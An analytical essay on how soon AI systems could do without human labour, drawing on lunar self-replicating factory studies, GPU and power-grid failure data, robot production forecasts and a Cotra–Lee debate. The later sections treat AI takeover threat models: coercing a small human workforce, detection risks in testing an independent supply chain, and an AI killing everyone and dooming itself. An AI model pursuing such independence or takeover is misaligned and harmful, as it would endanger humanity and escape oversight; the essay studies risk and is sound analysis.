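Physical labour has no row of its own because the NASA team gave all of it to robots, so the factory only had to build and direct them. On Earth, people still do much of this work. In the debate with Cotra, Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling through tight spaces to connect them. This labour is an import for an AI population, but a Tukey ratio would not count it.

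Cotra stresses that the milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. AI systems might be able to maintain a power plant through robots, but if companies still employ people to do it, there may be too few robots to take over once the people are gone. In the NASA team's terms, this would be qualitative closure without quantitative closure.

Cotra's definition is also stricter than NASA's. The lunar factory would copy one design using soil that is much the same for miles around. A growing AI population would use up its best sources of power and raw material and have to find others. It would also have to cope with heat and pollution from its own industry and protect itself against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. That requires new science, so information closure would have to include invention.

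### What is easier on Earth, and what is harder

A lunar engineer starts with a few machines and asks which parts they cannot make. On Earth, those parts are already made somewhere, so the question for AI independence is which jobs only people can do.

Raw materials are much less of a problem on Earth, which has concentrated ores, oil, wood and seawater. Rubber seals and plastic hoses are ordinary products here, but a lunar factory would struggle to make them from soil with only about 100 parts per million of carbon and 55 of hydrogen.

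Freight is also much cheaper on Earth. At the prices Metzger and colleagues assumed, landing a kilogram on the Moon costs about $40,000 in launches alone, while shipping a kilogram across an ocean costs well under a dollar. Industry on Earth therefore doesn't have to grow from a compact seed. It can use a lithography machine that outweighs the whole lunar factory, and one chip plant can supply a continent. Nights are shorter on Earth too, so a solar-powered plant needs only about a thirtieth as much energy storage to run through one.

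The existing stock of factories is the biggest advantage, but people built those factories for human hands, and they are scattered over the world. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be there to do whatever the machines cannot. Earth also has rain, rust and falling trees, which a factory on the Moon would not face.

The need for chips makes independence from human industry harder for AI than for a lunar factory. The factory could use crude controllers, such as the vacuum-tube circuits that *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) proposes, but today's AI systems could not run on them.

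For an AI population, the hardest vitamin to make is chips, which are also what it needs to reproduce. Each ton of chips a lunar industry imports can support thousands of tons of new machinery, but an AI population that imports its chips can double its mines, power plants and robots and still have no more room to run copies. Cotra expects that AI systems could at first make more copies by distilling themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient. But cutting the computing each copy needs to a tenth would allow only a little over three doublings, and further growth would take more chips.

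An AI population could use older chips if it had tens of times as much electricity for the same work, or accepted running more slowly. The Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, used graphics processors (GPUs) with 28-nanometre features, the class that China's new immersion machines can print in one exposure. Each GPU did about 4 trillion calculations a second on 235 watts. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does nearly 1,000 trillion less precise calculations a second on 700 watts, or about 80 times as many per watt. Some of that gain comes from the design, which engineers could reuse with older manufacturing methods.

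### Four ways to measure closure

The lunar studies measured closure by mass because launch costs depend on mass. That reason doesn't apply on Earth, and a high score by mass can hide a serious weakness.

A hypothetical site consists of a data centre with its own power plant, mines and workshops. It uses 10,000 tons of materials and parts a year and makes all but 10 tons of them. The other 10 tons include rubber seals for the 200 pumps that cool the chips and the power plant. A seal weighs half a kilogram and lasts two years on average, so the site uses about 100 a year. It keeps 25 spares and has to shut down if fewer than 180 pumps are working.

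If deliveries stop, the spares last three months. Pumps then fail at a rate of about 100 a year. Within another two and a half months, only 180 are left, and the site stops because it lacks an item that makes up 0.0005 percent of the materials it uses.

| Measure | Closure of the invented site |
|---|---|
| Mass of materials and parts | 99.9% |
| Kinds of part (makes 18,500 of 20,000) | 92.5% |
| Hours of work (machines do 970,000 of 1 million a year) | 97% |
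| Time until it stops after deliveries end | Between five and six months |

Ellery calls "near 100%" closure the most critical issue for self-replication. By mass this site already has it.

Counting kinds of part gives a better idea of how much industry is missing, since each of the 1,500 imported kinds has to be made somehow. But the count gives a washer the same weight as a lithography lens. Measuring hours of labour has a similar flaw, since the 3 percent of the work that people do could include answering the power plant's alarms.

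Time until failure comes closest to measuring what matters after a cut-off, provided one specifies whether parts, people or both are gone. But stockpiling parts can raise it without making the site any better at producing them. Two thousand seals, for example, weigh one ton and would last 20 years, though some other imported part would probably run out first. A long time until failure therefore doesn't show that a system is self-sufficient, which would require it to survive indefinitely.

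### Staying on and making more

Cotra distinguishes two tasks that "self-sufficient" can cover. To keep running, AI systems would have to repair and replace the equipment they depend on. To multiply beyond what better software allows, they would also have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and build more buildings and power plants.

Upkeep takes far less production than growth. Suppose an AI population runs on a million chips and 4 percent fail each year. It needs 40,000 new chips a year to stay the same size, but 1,040,000 to double in a year, which is 26 times as many. A chip plant much too small for rapid growth could therefore maintain the population. Upkeep would still require almost as many different processes as growth, though, because every kind of part eventually wears out.

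Upkeep is also more urgent than growth, because an AI population can put off growth for years but an electricity grid needs attention within hours. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, the power engineer Una considers what would happen if everyone left their posts. Coal plants draw on indoor bunkers that hold from 8 to a little over 24 hours of fuel, and people on bulldozers refill them from a pile outside. On average, an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Una thought many coal plants would shut down automatically within 12 to 18 hours.

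Other plants would last longer. Gas pipelines might hold their pressure for one to three days, nuclear plants might run for a few days to a week, and hydroelectric plants for days or weeks. But all of them share a grid, and when some shut down, the rest can fail too. In August 2003, a small fault shut down more than 265 North American power plants within hours, even with people working to contain it. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) likewise expects fossil-fuel plants to shut down within a day, and most emergency diesel generators to run for no more than one or two days.

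These are informed guesses, and Una's was made when coal supplied half of American electricity, far more than now. They also assume that nobody answers the alarms. An AI system connected to the controls could answer them, but it would need a machine to push coal. Warning also makes a big difference. Una thought that operators with time to prepare could split the grid into islands and switch off whole districts. Nuclear plants could then run for perhaps a year or more before they needed fuel, and hydroelectric plants until an essential part wore out. AI systems that expected to lose their human workers could make the same preparations.

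Data centres need steady attention too. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU machines were available 99.5 percent of the time, but engineers had to reset or reboot them after many errors and replace the GPUs that kept failing. One memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. Cui and colleagues estimate that a larger system would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover such failures. The whole of Delta went down eight times because of networks, file systems, maintenance and a tornado that disturbed the power supply, but never because of a GPU.

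An AI system could send most of the reset commands itself, but replacing a GPU is physical work. *ReviveMoE*, a 2026 paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. If that is the share of machines that fail each month, and nobody repairs them, half would be out of action in somewhere between 14 months and three years.

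Microsoft had a much better result when it sealed 855 servers in a capsule and left them on the seabed off Orkney for two years. Only eight failed, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data*. Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports a failure rate one-eighth that of a comparison group on land. The project's leader, Ben Cutler, attributed this to the absence of people on board. Servers like these can therefore run for a couple of years without on-site maintenance, but they were not packed with modern AI chips. People on shore still looked after the capsule's electricity supply, which reached it through a cable.

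A failing data centre would lose the ability to train new models before it lost the ability to run old ones. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), which covers 11 months on two of Meta's clusters, found that jobs on eight GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures. It projects that a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours. In a large training run, the GPUs work in step, so one broken machine can leave thousands of them idle until software removes it and restarts the job. A finished model can run as separate copies on small groups of GPUs, so a broken machine stops only the copies on it.

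### Living on salvage

An AI population cut off from people might not have to make chips for a long time, because the world would already be full of them. One highly capable AI system could start with a single chip, some solar panels and two robots under its control. The robots could gather more chips from houses and data centres, more panels from roofs, and parts for more robots. Each chip with power could run another copy of the system. Because the panels don't depend on the grid, the growing population could keep running after the grid collapsed and spend decades working out how to make chips again.

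An AI population might not have to rebuild today's chip industry, which companies designed for low cost rather than simplicity. Electron-beam lithography, for example, draws patterns directly on the wafer. Its machines are much simpler than extreme ultraviolet ones and can draw finer details, but they are very slow. If each took four days to pattern one layer on one wafer, it would take about 19,000 of them to match one extreme ultraviolet machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour. An AI population without competitors might build such a factory even though no company would. It would still need pure silicon, clean rooms and machines for all the other steps.

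The time salvage allows depends first on how long chips last. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that heavily used GPUs last three years at most. It also estimates that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year, based on a 54-day stretch in which Meta trained a model on 16,384 GPUs and faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. This estimate counts every interruption as a dead GPU. On Delta, a reset or reboot often fixed such faults, so the true rate of permanent failures was probably lower.

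In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the claim of a three-year lifespan to an anonymous paid interview and collects evidence against it. Google has said that some of its AI chips were still in full use after eight years, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that went on sale in 2020. Owners often replace GPUs because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, as happened with Titan. An AI population relying on salvaged hardware could not buy newer GPUs, so only physical failure would matter.

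The Titan supercomputer provides the best long record of GPU failures. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 of its older GPUs, of which 4,220 failed during nearly seven years of operation. That is about 4 percent a year if a typical GPU ran for six years. Position in the cabinets mattered a good deal. According to Goedecke, six-year survival in the best-cooled part ranged from just over 60 percent to more than 90 percent. Both main types of failure were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit board. Resistors are among the simplest electronic parts, so patient repair might have saved some of those GPUs.

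The table below shows how much of a stock would still work if failure rates stayed constant and nobody repaired anything.

| Failures per year | Based on | Working after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Microsoft's undersea servers | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 4% | Titan's older GPUs | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 9% | Meta's training run | 39% | 15% | 6% |

Real failure rates may well rise with age, and current GPUs are too new to show by how much. But the AI population could run a fraction of its chips and store the rest. If it had 10 million chips and kept one million running, with 9 percent of those failing each year, it would use up 90,000 a year and have spares for a century. This assumes that chips keep well in storage, and running fewer chips would leave far fewer AI copies to do the rebuilding.

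Solar panels are the most durable part of the scheme. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) reports a median of 5 failures per 10,000 panels a year in systems installed between 2000 and 2015, and says that well-built panels have worked outdoors for 30 years. *How Extreme Weather and System Aging Affect the US Photovoltaic Fleet* (Dreves, 2024) gives design lifetimes of 20, 30 or even 50 years for whole solar power systems.

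The electronics attached to the panels are less durable. *2024 Photovoltaic Inverter Reliability Workshop Summary Report & Proceedings* (Friedman, Hacke and colleagues, 2024) reports that inverters, which convert a panel's direct current to the grid's alternating current, last 10 to 12 years and account for over 60 percent of observed failures in solar power systems. One speaker at the workshop said that some replacement fans took a year to arrive in 2021, and that often only the original manufacturer can supply a control board. If that manufacturer has gone out of business, the owner may have to replace the whole inverter. Repairs are therefore already difficult while the rest of industry is running.

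Chips use direct current internally, so a good engineer could leave out the inverter but would still need some electronics to control the voltage. A 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts over the day and night, so an H100 needs about ten. Running it through a 12-hour night takes over 8 kilowatt-hours of storage, or more than a dozen car batteries, and batteries wear out much sooner than panels. The population could avoid batteries by working only in daylight, but it would lose more than half its computing time.

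Robots may be the weakest part. The salvage argument assumes that when one robot breaks, another can repair it. In Lee's example, a robot works for a week before its elbow motor wears out. If each repair takes two days of another robot's time, repairs use up two-sevenths of all the robots' work. If a repair takes more than seven days, the robots cannot keep up even if they do nothing else. They would also run short of parts, because ten thousand such robots would go through 520,000 elbow motors a year and soon use up the good ones from salvaged robots. Lee accepts that constant repair could work if AI systems needed only a few robots. The AI systems might also make do with sturdier machines or learn to rewind motors.

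The objection that the grid would fail within days is strong against AI systems in large data centres, but it doesn't apply to a small group with its own solar panels and robots. Such a group would have to make chips again before it ran out of something it could neither make nor find. Its existing chips and panels would probably last at least a decade or two, but its robots, batteries and power electronics could fail much sooner unless it learned to make or rebuild them.

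Nobody has a good estimate of how long it would take to make chips again. Lee guesses that people might need decades to restart the existing chip plants. A delay that long would leave little margin, but a simpler process might be quicker. If the group rebuilt in time, it would have met Cotra's definition from the start, even though it could not make chips when the people died.

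## How soon human inputs could end, and whether abruptly

If every human died tomorrow, AI systems would have to learn most of the world's industrial work from scratch, but in fifty years machines might already be doing nearly all of it. In their 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do without people.

Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, and had written in January that it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. Lee's median is fifty years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

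Lee and Cotra agree more about software than a reader would guess from these numbers. Lee would not be surprised if AI systems had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but doubts that there would be enough robot bodies for them to use those abilities. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical and software work in parallel, and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall.

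Cotra also takes seriously a route that needs few robots, in which a superintelligent system might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Most of their disagreement is about ordinary robots.

### Why the forecasts are forty years apart

Lee thinks robot hands are nowhere near as good as human ones, which have a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, the moderator, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so there is no touch data to train them on.

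Some tasks do not need a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. But the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. People have also handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s.

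These examples support Cotra's view that robots lack good control more than good hands, since crude hardware does skilled work when a person controls it. (The amputee still has a human shoulder, though, and often a second hand.)

They do not address Lee's other complaint, which is about wear. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years ago the robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. They still haven't, although the company has grown a lot. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins held them back.

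Cotra asked whether extrapolating would be right if everyone agreed the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but thinks reliability is much harder to forecast. Ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99 percent of cases, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. Lee expects that going from a robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable ones will take 10 to 20 years.

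That pace is not especially slow. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If output doubled every year, it would pass 100 million a year after about 13 years, well within Lee's range. Much of the gap between the forecasts therefore comes from their different starting points. Cotra thinks today's humanoids may already have adequate bodies, while Lee thinks the prototype has yet to be built.

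Lee and Cotra also expect different machines to do the work. Lee points out that for most tasks a simpler robot, perhaps bolted to the floor, can do 90 percent of the job more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person sets the box of parts beside it. Companies would then automate 95 to 99 percent of each job, hire people for the rest and expand with that mix of robots and workers. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over the remainder, because AI systems will have to handle new and surprising tasks.

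Lee and Cotra would therefore interpret a rapid spread of specialised machines, with few humanoids, differently. Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role, while Cotra would count any automation of the chain that makes and powers AI as progress. Lee allows that large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after engineers had redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

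### What robots could do in late 2026

Before the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. The models could not control a humanoid without a separately trained controller.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which several models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised ten household and light industrial tasks five times each. It then tried each task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

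Astra succeeded every time at the most factory-like task, fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. But the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

Tests on real robots show similar progress from a lower level. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from XDOF, a robotics company that tests models by having two-armed robots try 16 tasks 30 times each. Astra's average success rate was 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for the version released two months earlier. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

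Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, found that the September version of Astra was also too slow for most robot work because it had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. The model is too large to run on a robot, which would probably need a smaller onboard model in case the connection failed. The researchers Williams interviewed disagreed about whether general models will replace specialised ones in robotics.

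Google DeepMind has gone further towards factory use with a model trained specifically for robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced in November. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the humanoid Apollo 2 worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with 96 percent success. This was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or whether the robot kept up with the line. At 96 percent success, a robot that did the task 500 times a day would leave about 20 failures for somebody to put right, which is the division of labour Lee expects.

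Robotics progress has sped up. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) covers five sets of robot tasks tracked since January 2025 by Playground, a firm that sells robot evaluations. In the year to August 2026, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent. Three months later it was 43 percent. Playground's overall index rose more than ninefold in the same three months, but it measures the odds of beating an older robot model, so the rise does not mean that robots can do nine times as many things.

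These results favour Cotra on whether robots are limited more by software or by hardware. XDOF's success rate doubled in two months because the software controlling the robots improved. But none of the tests measured how long a robot lasts or what it costs to repair, and tests on simulated humanoids involve no physical wear.

### How fast robots could build more robots

Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found that humanoid production had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They ask what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. A factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, so construction would take up most of 2028.

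The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. World production of two of the main types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

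Other estimates are far higher. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from the car industry, which makes about 90 million cars a year with a total mass of 135 billion kilograms. If converted factories could turn half that mass into 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence.

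Todd's figure shows that there is enough metal and factory space, but mass is a poor guide here, as it was for vitamins. At six planetary reducers per humanoid, 840 million robots would need about 1,700 times as many reducers as the world now makes. Reducers don't require clean rooms, so production could grow quickly, but it could hardly grow that much in a year or two without a radical change in how factories make reducers or how robots use them.

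Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build robots, and they assume that ordinary people run the factories. Binder instead assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and can therefore operate machines for any physical job. The question is then how fast the whole industrial system could copy itself, which is the replication time of a national economy.

Binder uses a method of von Neumann's to estimate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The data come from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from figures on the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Such an economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

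The one-year replication time of NASA's lunar factory was a trial value, but Binder's replication time is an estimate based on real industries, including the ones that make machine tools. It describes growth after people are no longer needed and gives little indication of when that will be. Growth would be slower before then, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines for making them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

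### How many people AI would still need

Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but neither has counted them. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of production and track how the number shrinks. The count would depend on which workers were included, since the people who run power plants and chip factories also need farmers, builders and doctors.

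Cotra suggests that in the future, millions of robots might need only thousands of people to do odd jobs. Lee thinks they would need many more people, possibly tens or even hundreds of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered over so many places.

Scattering the remaining human work across many sites can greatly increase the number of people needed. Suppose an AI population depends on 50,000 mines, substations and chemical plants, and each needs ten minutes of human work a day. That is about 58,000 hours a week, or enough work for fewer than 1,500 full-time workers. But if the ten minutes can come at any moment and cannot wait, every site needs somebody on hand day and night. Covering a week takes at least four people on 40-hour shifts, so the sites would need more than 200,000 people in total. Cotra and Lee could therefore agree on how much work is left for people and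 still disagree a hundredfold on the headcount. Spare parts and backup machines would lower the headcount, because sites that can wait a week for a repair can share a travelling crew.

Cotra thinks the risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on whether AI systems need millions of people or only thousands. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group that they have coerced, or that willingly defects to them, could be enough. Such a group would also be easy to supply, since a thousand people eat roughly 200 tons of dry food a year, about ten truckloads, which an AI population could take from existing stocks for a long time. Ten million people need working farms, towns and hospitals. They are also spread over many countries, and forcing or persuading all of them without anyone noticing would be hard.

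In a small workforce, a single accident or illness could remove the only people who know a job. But AI systems' reliance on such a workforce gives the rest of humanity very little protection. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

### Whether the dependence would end abruptly

Even if automation advances steadily, AI's need for people might end all at once. The argument for this has three premises:

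1. An AI population needs every essential input, so it eventually stops if even one is missing.
2. People still supply the last few of these inputs, even when machines supply everything else.
3. Once machines can supply the last one too, the AI population needs nobody.

A population at 99.9 percent closure would fail without people just as surely as one at 50 percent. Reaching 100 percent would remove the dependence completely. NASA's row of robots that each lacked only a fuse is an extreme case of this dependence.

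The first premise is true by definition, but the list of essential inputs can change. Aluminium can replace copper in wiring, and older chips can replace new ones, though they use more electricity. Losing an input that has a substitute makes the population slower or smaller but does not end it.

Stocks also affect how soon a missing input matters. An AI population that could not refill a coal bunker would depend on people every day. One that could do everything except make chips would need people only when its GPUs wore out, which the research group AI Impacts estimates takes about five to seven years. The time an AI population could last without people might therefore rise gradually, from hours to months to decades, before becoming indefinite, though at every stage before the last it would still eventually fail without them.

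The second premise does not specify what the last few inputs have in common. If a thousand tasks remain and each needs its own machine, engineers will probably automate them one at a time over many years. But if they all need the same missing skill, one advance could remove most of them together. In the Artificial Analysis test, every model failed at laundry, which involves handling soft, floppy things, as does installing cables and hoses. The dispute over general-purpose and specialised robots is therefore relevant to how suddenly human inputs would end, as well as when, because general-purpose robots would make a sudden end more likely.

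Redesign could have a similar effect. Binder expects factories to stop imitating human workstations and mount tools directly on robot arms. If a standard pump slid out as one unit, a single swap would replace many different repair jobs at every site that used it.

People can lose their influence over AI systems long before the systems stop needing them, though the third premise is correct about that need. Engineers who know one particular machine can bargain or refuse while AI systems rely on them. If the systems can direct anyone wearing a camera and an earpiece, each worker is easy to replace. Lee thinks that arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. AI would still depend completely on human manual labor during that time, even as each worker mattered less and less.

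Binder makes the strongest case for a gradual change. If people must still do one task in 20, the economy can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks can move to the one that remains. The same formula limits a factory that imports some of its parts, except that the economy already has its workers. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach the 20-fold limit in a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

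The calculation assumes that freed workers can learn the remaining job and move to where it is. A 20-fold larger economy would also have many more mines and substations, so Lee's scattered tasks would multiply. Binder's argument about growth and the argument for an abrupt end to human inputs can still both be right. An economy that had grown 20-fold with people doing one task in 20 would stop if they all disappeared, so output could rise smoothly for years while the ability to survive without people arrives only at the end.

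People might not notice when human inputs stop being necessary. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people do a few tasks, and it is unclear how hard those people would be to replace. Cotra also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

A gradual decline in human inputs could also become abrupt. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng expects AI to depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, and argues that this industry cannot shrink smoothly. A chip plant breaks even at around 70 percent of capacity and cannot survive for long below 50 or 60 percent. If mass unemployment ruined the market for cars and phones, a chemical supplier might drop a product that AI chips also need, and qualifying a replacement takes two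 to three years. These thresholds depend on profit, so an AI company desperate for chips could pay a half-empty plant to stay open. But it would have to know which of thousands of suppliers was about to fail, and act before that happened.

### A supply chain that has never run without people

An AI system might wrongly believe that it no longer needed people. AI Impacts argues that a system that killed everyone without first running its whole supply chain would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still could not run a chip plant. Testing the whole supply chain first would risk detection, because people could notice an AI system making its own chips or maintaining its own electricity grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals.

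The argument applies only to systems with long-term goals, because those goals would give them a reason to survive. AI Impacts accepts this and adds that a system without such goals would also have less reason to kill everyone.

Readers of the LessWrong copy, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI), objected that a system able to kill everyone without warning would probably have secured its independence already, or would at least foresee the problem. They also suggested that it might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or that existing automated industry might keep it going for years while it learned to repair and expand that industry. It could also keep some people alive to do the work, possibly for generations. Another reader complained that AI Impacts had not tried to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so had missed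 obvious ways to reduce them.

The best of these replies is probably that the system would have years to learn, since it could rely on salvage for a while. That would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

AI systems might also do much of the testing openly, since they will gain experience running mines and chip plants if companies automate them for profit. But each company would test its own plant while the rest of the economy went on as usual. A plant that ran for a year with nobody inside could still depend on a technician at a supplier's factory or a driver who cleared the road. Such a dependence could go unnoticed until every human input stopped at once, and no company has a reason to try that.

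The argument does not apply to a reckless system. One LessWrong reader imagines an AI with modest abilities that seizes a large share of the world's computers, power and communications without thinking through the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is left to provide it.
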